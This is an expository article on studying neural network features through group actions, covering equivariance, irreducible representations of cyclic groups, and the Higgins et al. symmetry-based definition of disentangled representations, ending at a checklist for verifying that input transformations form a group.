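# Studying neural network features through group actions on the input

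## Groups, group actions and why researchers apply them to network features

A neural network converts an input, such as an image, into successive lists of numbers. The numbers at a given layer are the input's *features*, and the function from inputs to features is the *encoder*. Researchers can study what the features encode by transforming the input in a controlled way and recording how the features change. Group theory, the branch of algebra that deals with transformations one can combine and undo, limits the forms this change can take.

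A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and records how well each filter matches at each position, which gives one map of numbers per filter. If the image shifts sideways, each map shifts with it. But if a square image is rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, a filter's new map is generally not a rotated copy of its old one. For example, a filter that responds to edges that are bright above and dark below no longer responds to them after the rotation, because they are now bright on the left and dark on the right. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) showed that the map a filter produces on the rotated image equals the rotated map that the same filter, turned backwards by 90 degrees, produces on the original. If the network contains all four rotated copies of a filter, their maps therefore rotate and trade places in a cycle when the image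 turns, so the set of maps changes by a fixed rule even though no single map does.

We can get a smaller example by keeping only the largest value in each of the four maps. Each image then has four features, $(a_0, a_1, a_2, a_3)$, and a quarter-turn of the image changes them to $(a_3, a_0, a_1, a_2)$. For example, an image with features $(5, 1, 3, 1)$ becomes one with features $(1, 5, 1, 3)$. This rule doesn't depend on what the image shows.

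### Groups, actions and orbits

A *group* is a set of transformations that can be composed, where composing any two members gives another member. Composition is associative, so $(g_1 g_2) g_3 = g_1 (g_2 g_3)$. The set includes an identity $e$ that does nothing, and every $g$ has an inverse $g^{-1}$ that undoes it. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, two quarter-turns make a half-turn, and a turn of 270 degrees undoes a turn of 90. Blurring an image does not belong to any group of image transformations, because no transformation can restore the lost detail.

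The four quarter-turns are an example of the *cyclic group* $C_N$, which consists of $N$ steps around a circle, the last of which returns to the start. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) uses a small artificial world with several cyclic groups. A single object moves on a grid and reappears at the opposite edge when it steps off, and its colour changes in discrete steps around a circle of hues.

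A *group action* specifies what the elements of a group transform, which the definition of a group leaves open. It assigns to each group element $g$ and each member $x$ of some set a member $gx$ of the same set, with $ex = x$ and $g_1(g_2 x) = (g_1 g_2)x$. The second condition means, for example, that turning by 90 degrees twice must have the same effect as turning by 180 degrees once. One group can act on many sets. $C_4$ acts on small grey images and on large colour ones by moving pixels, and in the example above it also acts on lists of four features by cycling them.

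The *orbit* of an input is everything that the group can turn it into. A photograph of a teapot normally has an orbit of four images under quarter-turns. The letter S has an orbit of two, since a half-turn leaves it as it was, and a plus sign has an orbit of one. Two orbits are either identical or have no member in common, so a group sorts any set it acts on into separate classes, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) treats as central to the modern notion of symmetry. Pixel positions have orbits as well. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) divides the cells of an image grid into sets of four that quarter-turns permute cyclically. (On a grid with an odd number of rows, the centre cell is an orbit by itself.)

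Several groups can act at once. The *direct product* $G_1 \times G_2$ consists of pairs $(g_1, g_2)$ whose parts compose separately, so every element of $G_1$ commutes with every element of $G_2$, meaning that they can be applied in either order with the same result. In the grid world, the full group is $C_N \times C_N \times C_N$, with one factor each for horizontal steps, vertical steps and colour steps. Higgins and colleagues call features disentangled when they split into parts that each change under only one factor of a direct product.

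Some groups look like direct products but are not. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) gives the example of the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Each is a rotation, either alone or combined with one fixed reflection, but a quarter-turn and a reflection give different results depending on their order, so the group is not the direct product of its reflections and its rotations. Among cyclic groups, $C_6$ is the direct product of $C_2$ and $C_3$, but $C_4$ is not a product of two smaller groups. The only candidate is $C_2 \times C_2$, where every element is its own inverse, but a quarter-turn in $C_4$ is not. The 2018 paper by Higgins and colleagues states that $C_N$ may decompose whenever $N$ is not prime, but wrongly gives $N = 4$ as its example.

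### Equivariance and invariance

Write $f$ for the encoder, $x$ for an input and $g$ for an element of the group. The encoder is *equivariant* if, for every $g$ and every $x$,

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x).$$

The $g$ on the left of this equation moves the input's pixels before the encoder runs, while the $g$ on the right transforms the features after the encoder has run. This second transformation is called the *feature action*. In the four-filter example, the left-hand $g$ turns the photograph and the right-hand $g$ cycles four numbers. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use separate symbols, $f(\rho_1(g)x) = \rho_2(g)f(x)$, which is longer but harder to misread. Their standard case is a convolutional layer and a shift by a whole number of pixels, where the input and output shift by the same amount except near the border.

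*Invariance* is the special case in which the feature action does nothing, so that $f(gx) = f(x)$. For example, the sum $a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3$ is invariant under quarter-turns. It is 10 for both the image with features $(5, 1, 3, 1)$ and the rotated one. If $H$ is equivariant and $F$ is invariant, then $F(H(gx)) = F(gH(x)) = F(H(x))$, so their composition is invariant. If $H$ is arbitrary, the composition is generally not invariant. Many image classifiers therefore stack equivariant layers and put an invariant one at the end.

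Some encoders have no feature action. Suppose an encoder's only feature is the average brightness of the top half of the image. Two photographs can have the same value for this feature but differ in the average brightness of their right halves. A counterclockwise quarter-turn moves the right half to the top, so the two photographs now have different feature values, and no rule that uses only the old value can give both new ones. Sun (2026) states in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* that a feature action exists exactly when inputs with the same features still have the same features after each transformation. One can then define $g\,f(x)$ as $f(gx)$ without contradiction, and this definition satisfies the rules of a group action because the action on the inputs does.

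### Linear group representations and their smallest parts

In the example, a quarter-turn multiplies the feature vector by a matrix:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A half-turn multiplies it by $P^2$, and $P^4$ is the identity matrix. A group action like this, in which each element $g$ acts on a vector space as an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ and $\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$, is a *linear group representation*. (Machine-learning researchers also use "representation" for the features themselves.) Cohen and Welling (2014) point out in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* that without the product rule, two rotations by 180 degrees about the same axis might fail to bring the features back to where they began.

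Matrices make it possible to break an action into parts. A linear group representation is *irreducible* if the only subspaces that the whole group maps to themselves are zero and the full space. The cycling of four features is reducible and splits as follows.

- The direction $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ stays as it is.
- The direction $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ changes sign with each quarter-turn.
- The vectors $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$ span a plane. A quarter-turn carries the first to the second and the second to minus the first, which is a rotation of the plane by 90 degrees. No line in the plane stays in place under that rotation, so the plane does not split further.

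The image with features $(5, 1, 3, 1)$ has coefficient 2.5 for the constant part and 1.5 for the alternating part, and its part in the plane has coordinates $(1, 0)$. For the rotated image, with features $(1, 5, 1, 3)$, the coefficients are 2.5 and −1.5 and the coordinates are $(0, 1)$. These parts can be found without labeled images, and for edge filters they are easy to interpret. The constant part gives the overall strength of edges, the alternating part compares horizontal with vertical edges, and the part in the plane gives the direction in which the image gets brighter.

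By Maschke's theorem, such a splitting always exists for a finite group. After a suitable change of basis, the matrices of any linear group representation of the group consist of small blocks along the diagonal, each from an irreducible representation, with zeros elsewhere. So anyone who knows the group's irreducible linear group representations knows every linear feature action that the group can have. Ông and Bökman (2026) use this theorem to design their networks in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*.

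### The rotation matrices of a cyclic group

For $C_N$ the full list is short. Apart from one or two cases on a line, each irreducible linear group representation acts on a plane, and one step of the group multiplies a point in that plane by

$$R_k = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi k}{N} & -\sin\frac{2\pi k}{N}\\[4pt] \sin\frac{2\pi k}{N} & \cos\frac{2\pi k}{N} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $R_k$ rotates the plane through $k/N$ of a full turn. Taking $j$ steps means multiplying by $R_k$ $j$ times, which rotates the plane through $jk/N$ of a turn. After $N$ steps the plane has made $k$ full turns. Since $N$ steps of the group give the identity, which changes nothing, $k$ must be a whole number, called the *frequency*. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) explains the name by noting that rotating the input by an angle $\theta$ rotates the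 features by $k\theta$.

Frequencies above $N/2$ add nothing new. A step of $(N-k)/N$ of a turn forwards is the same as $k/N$ of a turn backwards, much as a spoked wheel on film can appear to roll in reverse, and the two differ only by a mirror reflection of the plane. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) accordingly stops its list at the largest whole number not above $N/2$. Frequency 0 gives a line on which nothing happens. If $N$ is even, frequency $N/2$ gives a line on which each step flips the sign. For a circle of twelve hues the list looks like this:

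| Frequency $k$ | Acts on | Effect of one step | Steps until the features first return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a line | none | 1 |
| 1 | a plane | rotation by 30° | 12 |
| 2 | a plane | rotation by 60° | 6 |
| 3 | a plane | rotation by 90° | 4 |
| 4 | a plane | rotation by 120° | 3 |
| 5 | a plane | rotation by 150° | 12 |
| 6 | a line | change of sign | 2 |

The dimensions add up to twelve for a general reason. *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory* (2024) shows that when a cyclic group shifts $n$ coordinates around in a ring, the space splits into exactly one copy of each entry on the list. For $n = 4$, this is the split of four features into a constant, an alternating part and a plane. The change of basis that produces the split is the discrete form of the Fourier transform that Cohen and Welling (2014) use for functions on a circle.

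The simplest features with frequency 1 for an object at position $x$ are $\cos(2\pi x/N)$ and $\sin(2\pi x/N)$, which space the positions evenly around a circle. A single feature equal to $x$ would not work as well, because no one matrix acting on that number can produce both the ordinary steps and the jump from the last position back to the first.

Frequency matters for interpretation, as the last column of the table shows. A pair of features with frequency 2 returns to its starting values after six of the twelve hues, so it takes the same values for opposite hues. Someone who sees only those two features could not tell red from cyan. Sun reports that frequencies 1 and 2 hold 84–88% of the energy (roughly, the squared size) of hue orbits in the features of real vision networks.

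### From constancy in perception to symmetry in physics

The idea of studying perception through what changes and what stays the same is much older than deep learning. The American psychologist James J. Gibson held that perception picks up information directly from structures in the light around an observer that persist while other things change, without needing to reconstruct the scene by elaborate inference. In his 1979 book on visual perception, he listed changes through which such structures can persist, including a change of illumination, a change in the point of observation, a move from one overlapping sample of the scene to the next, and a local disturbance. Higgins and colleagues recount in their 2018 paper that psychologists soon took up group theory to make this idea precise. Progress quickly stalled, according to their 2022 review, and computer vision took decades to make practical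 use of the mathematics.

Physics gives a more successful precedent. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that continuous symmetries of the laws of motion correspond to conserved quantities. Symmetry under shifts in time corresponds to conservation of energy, symmetry under shifts in space to conservation of momentum, and symmetry under rotations to conservation of angular momentum. Physicists also use symmetry for classification. In quantum mechanics, the states of an elementary system transform according to an irreducible linear representation of a group, and physicists use the labels of these representations to sort elementary systems into kinds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In 1962 Murray Gell-Mann used a gap in such a classification to predict the omega-minus particle, which experimenters found two years later.

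Researchers hope to use irreducible parts to classify a network's features, as physicists do with particles. The physicist Eugene Wigner gave the linearity of quantum state space as an essential reason why symmetry is so effective in quantum mechanics. A network's encoder, by contrast, is nonlinear, so a linear action on its features is not guaranteed, and researchers need experiments to determine whether one exists.

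The merging problem can also occur in the images themselves, before any network is involved. When a solid object turns in depth, new parts of it come into view, so two objects with identical fronts and different backs look alike at first and different later. Cohen and Welling conclude in their 2014 paper that three-dimensional motions act on scenes and not on images, and they build a model that infers a hidden description of the scene for the group to act on.

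### Discarding a transformation or keeping track of it

Most research on object recognition treated pose and lighting as nuisances and aimed for features invariant to them. This is sensible for a fixed task such as counting the objects on a table, where the answer should not depend on their colours or the lighting. But it causes problems when an intermediate layer discards the information too early. Cohen and Welling argue in their 2016 paper that invariant features make it impossible to check whether parts are in the right spatial arrangement. A detector that responds to an eye in the same way wherever and however it appears cannot help to distinguish a face from a jumble of facial parts.

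Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made a similar case in 2011. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) describes their transforming autoencoder, a network made of small groups of units called capsules. Each capsule outputs numbers describing a visual entity's pose and the probability that the entity is present. The network is given an image and a desired shift and must produce the shifted image, which it can do only if the pose numbers encode the entity's position. Preliminary experiments extended this to more general two-dimensional transformations and to changes of viewpoint in three dimensions.

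A set of equivariant features can include invariant ones. Some units may ignore colour and vary with position while others do the reverse, so the layer as a whole keeps information about both. Higgins and colleagues illustrate the drawback of full invariance with two classes of robots, one with bodies and one without. If an encoder maps every robot in a class to the same point, the classes are trivial to tell apart, but the robots can no longer be grouped by the shape of their arms.

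This example is part of the 2022 review's larger argument that neuroscience should follow physics in turning from static objects to the transformations that a representation reflects. The review uses recent machine learning as its supporting case. It reasons that brains evolved in a physical world and the tasks worth solving concern physical things, so a good representation should reflect physical structure, which physicists found through symmetry transformations. When a system has to reuse its features for tasks not yet known, there is no way to know in advance which transformations are safe to discard, so it is better to keep them in an orderly form. The review also cites primate face-processing areas, where single neurons respond in proportion to change along one axis of a space of faces and hardly at all to changes in other directions. Some of these neurons match single units of artificial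 networks trained to separate factors of variation.

The argument from evolution makes the approach plausible but doesn't show that brains or networks work this way. The neural evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish a group action. A graded response along an axis is consistent with one, but researchers would also want to see that two changes in succession have the same effect as their composition, and that taking a cyclic attribute through a full cycle returns the activity to its starting point. According to the review itself, the artificial networks in question often lose this cyclic structure.

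The review reported that building symmetry into a network usually works better than letting the network learn it from transformed training examples. However, *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) cites more recent work in which networks without built-in symmetry do better for the same amount of computation. This gives researchers less reason to design equivariant networks and more reason to study ordinary ones, because the equivariance a network learns in training may be imperfect and its form isn't known in advance.

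### A prediction that needs no labels

Researchers usually test whether features encode an attribute by training a small classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples to predict the attribute from the features. Testing for equivariance requires no labels, only inputs and a transformation $g$. One computes $f(x)$ and $f(gx)$ for each image $x$ and checks whether a single rule maps the first to the second. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states a stronger hypothesis, that one linear map, the same for every input, should explain how a network's activations change when the input rotates. The group structure also allows checks that ordinary curve-fitting does not. If a matrix $M$, fitted on some images, describes the effect of a quarter-turn, then $M^2$ should predict the effect of half-turns, even though none were used in the fitting, and $M^4$ should return the features to their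 original values.

Such a test also measures something different from what a probe measures. Sun gives a minimal example in which the input is a pair $(u, v)$, the encoder keeps only $u$, and the transformation swaps the two. A probe can recover $u$ perfectly, but the features after the swap cannot be predicted from the original features, because they equal $v$, which the encoder discarded.

The researcher still has to supply the transformation, which is easy for rotations and much harder for a change of facial expression. Passing the test is not informative by itself, because an encoder that outputs zero for every image satisfies $f(gx) = g\,f(x)$ exactly, and so does one that copies the pixels. The form of the feature action is informative, meaning which irreducible parts appear, at which frequencies, and in which features.

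## The definition of a disentangled representation by Higgins et al.

By 2018 many researchers were trying to train networks with *disentangled* features, which meant roughly that each factor behind the data, such as an object's position, size or colour, is represented separately. They disagreed on the details, and Higgins and colleagues list three open questions in their 2018 paper: what counts as a "generative factor" of the data, whether each factor should take up one feature or may take up several, and whether the factors must line up with the axes of feature space in one particular way. People mostly judged results by eye. Scores existed for artificial datasets with known factors, but they were based on different answers to these questions, so two scores could give conflicting results for the same network.

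One dataset can have several equally good lists of generative factors. A program that draws coloured shapes may store a colour as a hue or as amounts of red, green and blue, and someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which. Higgins and colleagues therefore base their definition on transformations. Moving the hue one step around the colour circle is the same operation however the program stores colours, and it does not change the shape's position.

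### World states, observations and features

The definition starts from a set $W$ of world states, for example all the combinations of position and colour that an object can have. A *generative process* $b: W \to O$ turns each state into an observation. In the simplest case, it is a graphics program that draws an image. An encoder $h: O \to Z$ turns the observation into features. Here $f = h \circ b$ denotes the composite map from states to features. A group $G$ acts on $W$ and is a direct product $G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$, with one factor for each kind of change.

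The features are disentangled with respect to this decomposition of $G$ if three conditions hold:

1. $G$ has an action on $Z$.
2. The map $f$ is equivariant, so $f(gw) = g\,f(w)$ for every $g$ in $G$ and every state $w$.
3. $Z$ splits into parts $Z_1 \oplus \dots \oplus Z_n$ such that $G_i$ changes only $Z_i$ and leaves all the other parts as they are.

With two factors, the split means that

$$(g_1, g_2)(z_1, z_2) = (g_1 z_1,\; g_2 z_2).$$

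These conditions allow each part to have any number of dimensions and any basis, so whether a factor needs one feature or several depends on the group. The parts never mix, which is why Higgins and colleagues compare them to separate representations and suggest that a system could add new parts as it encounters new aspects of the world.

The stricter *linear* version also requires $G$ to act on $Z$ by matrices, so that each part of $Z$ carries a linear group representation of its own factor of $G$. This would help an agent predict the results of its own moves, because it could learn a matrix for each move more efficiently than an arbitrary function.

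Someone studying an existing network usually has images but no access to world states. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) restates the linear version of the definition for this case, using a group that acts on the data and an encoder that maps data to features. If no two states produce the same image, this agrees with the original, because $g$ can then act on images by sending $b(w)$ to $b(gw)$.

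### The grid world in numbers

With $N$ columns, $N$ rows and $N$ colours, the grid world has $N^3$ states. Higgins and colleagues give an explicit map from these states to three complex numbers. If $\omega = e^{2\pi i/N}$ is the point one $N$th of the way around a circle of radius 1, the map is

$$f(x, y, c) = (\omega^x,\; \omega^y,\; \omega^c).$$

Each of the three entries is a point on the circle, which is equivalent to the cosine and sine pair of frequency 1, so together they make six ordinary features.

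Let $N = 12$, which gives 1,728 states and steps of 30 degrees, and count columns, rows and colours from 0. An object in column 2 and row 0 with colour 3 sits at angles of 60, 0 and 90 degrees on the three circles. Its features are $(0.5,\ 0.87,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1)$. A step to the right multiplies them by

$$M_x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & -0.5 & 0&0&0&0\\ 0.5 & 0.87 & 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

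The result is $(0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1)$, which are the features of an object in column 3 with the same row and colour. The same matrix maps the features of column 11 back to those of column 0. The matrix for a vertical step has the rotation block in the middle, and the matrix for a colour step has it at the bottom right. The blocks don't overlap, so the three kinds of step commute on the features as they do in the world, and all the conditions of the linear version hold.

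### Direct sums and tensor products

Putting the three circles side by side is a *direct sum*. The feature vector is a list of separate parts, and the matrices are block-diagonal. One can also combine two linear group representations in a *tensor product*, whose vectors contain every product of an entry from one vector with an entry from the other. The simplest case multiplies the complex number for the column by the one for the colour:

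$$\omega^x \cdot \omega^c = \omega^{x + c}$$

This number also transforms linearly, but a step to the right and a step in hue each rotate it by 30 degrees, so the rotation doesn't reveal which step occurred. The plane containing the number is irreducible, so no change of basis will separate position from colour.

By a standard theorem, every irreducible linear group representation of $G_1 \times G_2$ over the complex numbers is a tensor product of one for $G_1$ and one for $G_2$. If one of the two is trivial, meaning that every group element acts as the number 1, then only the other group can change vectors in the product. A linear disentangled representation can contain any number of irreducible parts of this kind, but Higgins and colleagues exclude parts in which both factors are non-trivial.

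Suppose a layer has one unit for each combination of four columns and four colours, and exactly one unit is active at a time. Every step changes which unit is active, so the group acts by permutation matrices. A linear readout can recover both the column and the colour. Over the complex numbers, however, the layer's 16 dimensions split into one that never changes, three that change only with the column, three that change only with the colour, and nine that change with both, which make the features entangled.

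*Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) generalises the definition by gathering all irreducible parts of the same type into one subspace. This decomposition exists for every compact group, including all finite groups and the rotations of space, whether or not the group is a direct product. In the example with 16 units, each mixed type would have its own subspace.

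### What a trained network learned

Higgins and colleagues also trained a network, CCI-VAE, on images of the grid world. It compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Its training objective limits how much information these numbers carry and loosens the limit as training goes on. Three of the learned features were each roughly proportional to one attribute. The first, for example, was about $\lambda_x x$ for some constant $\lambda_x$, so a step to the right adds $\lambda_x$ to it and barely affects the other two. Adding a constant is not a linear operation, because it moves the zero vector. It also does not reproduce the wrap-around, because a step off the right-hand edge would have to take the feature from its highest value back to its lowest. The paper supports approximate equivariance with images reconstructed while one feature varied and plots of grid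 positions in feature space, but it gives no measured error.

The lost wrap-around matters less for the general definition than for the linear one. If the proportionality were exact, a step to the right could add $\lambda_x$ in every column except the last, where it would subtract $11\lambda_x$. This rule is awkward, but it is a group action, and the three conditions would hold. As noted earlier, no matrix can carry out such a rule on a single number, so the linear version needs at least two features for each attribute.

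CCI-VAE also did much worse on more varied images. *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) trained it on rotated handwritten digits. When every image showed a 4, one feature roughly captured the rotation, but when the images included all ten digits, the effect of rotation spread across the features and did not fit into any low-dimensional subspace.

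### Why rotations in three dimensions do not split by axis

Higgins et al. show that, under their definition, the features representing an object's orientation can't be split into three disentangled parts, one for the angle about each axis, because rotations about different axes don't commute.

Rotating a ball twice can leave it in a different orientation depending on the order of the rotations. For example, a quarter-turn about the left-right axis moves the top point of the ball to the front, and a quarter-turn about the front-back axis then leaves it there, because it lies on that axis. In the opposite order, the turn about the front-back axis moves the point to one side, and the turn about the left-right axis leaves it there.

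Now suppose that the features did split into one part per axis. Each turn would change only its own part, so the order of the turns could not affect the features. By equivariance, the two different orientations would then have the same features. Doing both turns and then undoing the first before the second would also leave the features unchanged, even though it moves the ball. The rotations of three-dimensional space form a simple group, which implies that if one rotation other than the identity has no effect under some action, then no rotation has any effect under that action. The encoder would therefore have to ignore orientation altogether.

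So all rotations have to share one part of the representation. That part can still be separate from colour, because recolouring an object and rotating it commute. The transformations within a factor don't have to commute with each other. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues describe three tables, each with a cube and a pyramid. The order of two rearrangements matters if both move cubes or both move pyramids, but not if one moves cubes and the other moves pyramids. The group of all rearrangements is therefore a direct product, with one factor for cubes and one for pyramids.

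Bouchacourt and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since many natural changes don't commute. Even rotating and shifting a flat picture can give different results depending on the order. They propose a looser definition, in which each kind of transformation has its own operator, which may change all the features. This definition allows factors that don't commute, but gives up the split into parts.

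### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Earlier in 2018, Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer had grouped people's expectations of disentangled features into three categories. Higgins and colleagues use these categories to compare their definition with older intuitions.

*Modularity* means that a single feature encodes at most one factor. Everyone agreed on this requirement. The definition keeps it but replaces generative factors with factors of the group, and single features with parts of the representation. The result can differ from what people expected, as the three angles of rotation show.

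*Compactness* means that each factor takes up only one feature. Most recent methods and scores assumed it, but many others did not. The definition doesn't require it, and the linear version often rules it out, as the circles in the grid world show.

*Explicitness* means that a linear map can recover the values of all factors from the features. Only the stricter version of the definition by Higgins et al. requires linearity. Higgins et al. say that their definition agrees with the general view that the features should capture every factor, but the factors depend on the chosen decomposition of $G$. If $G$ is decomposed into one factor for all changes of position and one for colour, a part of the representation may mix rows with columns.

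But the three conditions do not imply completeness. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, point out that an encoder with the same output for every input satisfies them all if every group element leaves the features unchanged. They call such an encoder "perfectly modular but also completely useless". To exclude it, they suggest requiring either a *faithful* action, in which different group elements act differently on the features, or a decoder that recovers all the factors exactly.

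Requiring a faithful action is not quite enough. An encoder that outputs six zeros for every state of the grid world is equivariant under the $6 \times 6$ matrices above, since a matrix maps zero to zero, and the action is faithful because different group elements have different matrices. To rule out this encoder, the action would have to be faithful on the set of feature vectors that the encoder produces. Recoverability already rules it out, but allows any invertible mixing of the factors, so it is useful only together with modularity. Zhang and Sugiyama prove that if an encoder has both properties, each factor can be decoded from its own part of the feature vector alone.

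One might also want the reverse guarantee, that each part contains only information about its own transformation. Bouchacourt and colleagues read the definition this way and prove that no continuous encoder can satisfy it for a finite group acting on the space of all images. Their simplest example is an image of three pixels in a ring, which the group shifts. Most such images have an orbit of three, so the part that records the shift must take three values. An all-black image looks the same after every shift, so for that image the part can take only one value, which doesn't match the others. Nearly symmetric images are also a problem. If an equilateral triangle has a tiny dent in one corner, rotating it by 120 degrees hardly changes the image, but the part that records the rotation has to jump to a different value.

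The 2018 conditions are weaker than this. For images of three pixels, an encoder that simply copies the pixels satisfies them. The average brightness stays fixed under shifts, and what remains lies in a plane that each shift rotates by 120 degrees, with the all-black image at the centre. That plane contains information about what the image shows as well as about how far it has shifted. The theorem therefore leaves the definition standing, but it makes it unrealistic to hope for features that keep an object's pose wholly separate from its shape, at least when some of the shapes are symmetric. (The grid world avoids the problem because every step in it produces a new state.)

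### Equivariance alone is cheap

Suppose $f$ is one-to-one, so that different states have different features. Then one can always define an action on the features by finding the state that produced $z$, transforming it, and encoding the result.

$$g\,z = f\!\left(g\,f^{-1}(z)\right)$$

With this action, $f$ is equivariant for any group, however strange the encoder is. Higgins and colleagues mention the construction briefly. In *Transformation Coding*, Shakerinava, Mondal and Ravanbakhsh (2022) conclude that equivariance alone hardly constrains an encoder, and that what matters is how simple the action on the features is. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) includes a proof that an invertible map is equivariant under exactly one action on its outputs, so we cannot choose a simpler action once the encoder is fixed.

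An extreme example is an encoder whose only feature is a different random serial number for each of the 1,728 states in the grid world. This encoder is equivariant, but its feature action for a step to the right is a table with 1,728 entries, and nobody would learn anything about the world from that table.

The split excludes the serial numbers. Vertical steps and colour steps connect all the states in a column, so a part that these steps leave unchanged can depend only on the column. But it can depend on the column in any way. For example, a feature that equals 7 in column 0, 2 in column 1 and 11 in column 2 is allowed as long as the twelve values are all different.

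Linearity removes most of this freedom when there are few features. In a plane, each step must multiply the features by the same fixed matrix. Up to a change of basis, the columns then lie on a circle, and each step turns them by the same multiple of 30 degrees. When there are many features, linearity alone constrains little. With one unit for each of the 1,728 states, every transformation of the states permutes the units, which is a linear map. But this layer fails the split for the same reason as the layer with 16 units. The definition therefore has content only when it requires both the split and linearity.

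The looser definition by Bouchacourt and colleagues is more vulnerable to this problem. It doesn't require a split, so any one-to-one encoder satisfies it unless we also require the group to act on the representation by matrices, as the linear form of their definition does.

### States with the same features

If $f$ is not one-to-one, it has a feature action only if inputs with equal features still have equal features after every transformation. Some encoders that discard information meet this condition. For example, an encoder that ignores colour completely gives a red object and an otherwise identical blue one the same features before and after every step, so it has a feature action in which colour steps do nothing.

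Others fail because different world states can give the same image, as with the two objects that have identical fronts and different backs. A ball behind a screen also gives the same image whether it is red or blue, but the images differ once it rolls out. An encoder that records the colour of visible balls therefore has no feature action for this movement. The problem lies in the generative process $b$, so better training of the encoder can't fix it.

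Higgins and colleagues reply that an observer who can act may remove the ambiguity, for instance by looking behind the screen. That is a reasonable answer for a robot, but it doesn't help with a classifier that receives one photograph at a time. For such a classifier, the definition still doesn't cover transformations that hide or reveal parts of a scene.

### Where the decomposition comes from

The definition takes the decomposition of $G$ as given, and the choice affects the outcome. Consider only columns and colours, with 12 of each. The usual factors are steps to the right and steps in hue. But the same group is also the direct product of two other factors. One consists of diagonal steps, which move the object to the right and advance the hue at the same time, and the other consists of steps in hue alone. The features

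$$(\omega^x,\; \omega^{c - x}),$$

with $\omega = e^{2\pi i/12}$ as before, are linear and perfectly disentangled with respect to this decomposition. A diagonal step leaves $c - x$ unchanged, and a step in hue leaves $x$ unchanged. Yet the second feature is a blend of colour and position that hardly anyone would call disentangled.

A decomposition can also be too fine. The group $C_{12}$ is the direct product of $C_3$ and $C_4$, which here are the hue changes by multiples of four steps and by multiples of three steps. Both kinds of change rotate the circle described above, so the circle is entangled with respect to this finer decomposition, even though it represented colour well. To satisfy the definition, we would have to replace the circle with a pair of features of frequency 4, which only the $C_3$ factor changes, and a pair of frequency 3, which only the $C_4$ factor changes.

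Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that unnatural decompositions exist. They assume that the structure of the world makes one decomposition natural, and they expect agents to discover it through *active perception*, by acting and observing what stays the same. For example, they suggest that experiments with gravity could separate vertical from horizontal movements. They connect this with Francesco Locatello and colleagues' proof that no method can learn disentangled features without labels unless the model or the data contain some helpful bias. Acting on the world is one way to supply this bias. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that an agent needs to see transitions between states, not just a collection of still observations.

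This is plausible, but it makes the natural decomposition depend on which actions the agent has. For an agent in the grid world with one button for diagonal steps and another for hue, the diagonal decomposition would be natural. Higgins et al. leave the search for good decompositions to future work, and the problem remains. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) calls the definition convincing and principled but notes that unsupervised methods have no access to the true factors, so they often rely on conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement.

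The difficulty is smaller for a researcher who examines a trained network, because choosing the transformations also sets the decomposition. The result then holds only for that decomposition, so a network that fails to separate hue from horizontal position might still separate another pair of changes that the researcher did not try.

### Irreversible actions

This definition assumes that the transformations form a group, but many events in the world do not. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, examine what happens without this assumption. They treat two sequences of actions as the same if they lead to the same result from every state. For example, on a $2 \times 2$ grid that wraps around, a step up is the same as a step down, and a step left is the same as a step right. That leaves four distinct actions: staying put, moving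 vertically, moving horizontally, and doing both.

Dean and colleagues show that if every action is possible in every state, two of the group properties always hold. Staying put is an identity, and composition is associative. But an action has an inverse only if the agent can undo it, and an agent that eats an item can't put it back. An agent whose features reflect only the reversible actions would therefore miss part of how its world works, so Dean and colleagues extend both the equivariance condition and the split to actions that don't form a group. They also give an algorithm that computes the full multiplication table of an agent's actions in a small finite world, including whether each action has an inverse.

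## Choosing input transformations and checking that they form a group

A study of how features respond to transformations begins with a list of candidate transformations and a set of inputs for them to act on. Suppose a researcher wants to rotate photographs and record what happens in one layer of a vision network. The researcher can check the list in four steps before running the network.

1. Compose every pair of transformations on the list and add any result that is missing. Turns by 90 and 180 degrees, for example, compose to a turn by 270.
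2. Include the transformation that does nothing. Software can break this condition, for instance when a rotation routine saves its result as a compressed JPEG file and so alters the image even at 0 degrees.
3. Find an inverse for each transformation. The same inverse has to work for every input.
4. Decide whether the group is finite or continuous, and choose which elements to test.

Associativity needs no check, because the composition of functions is always associative.

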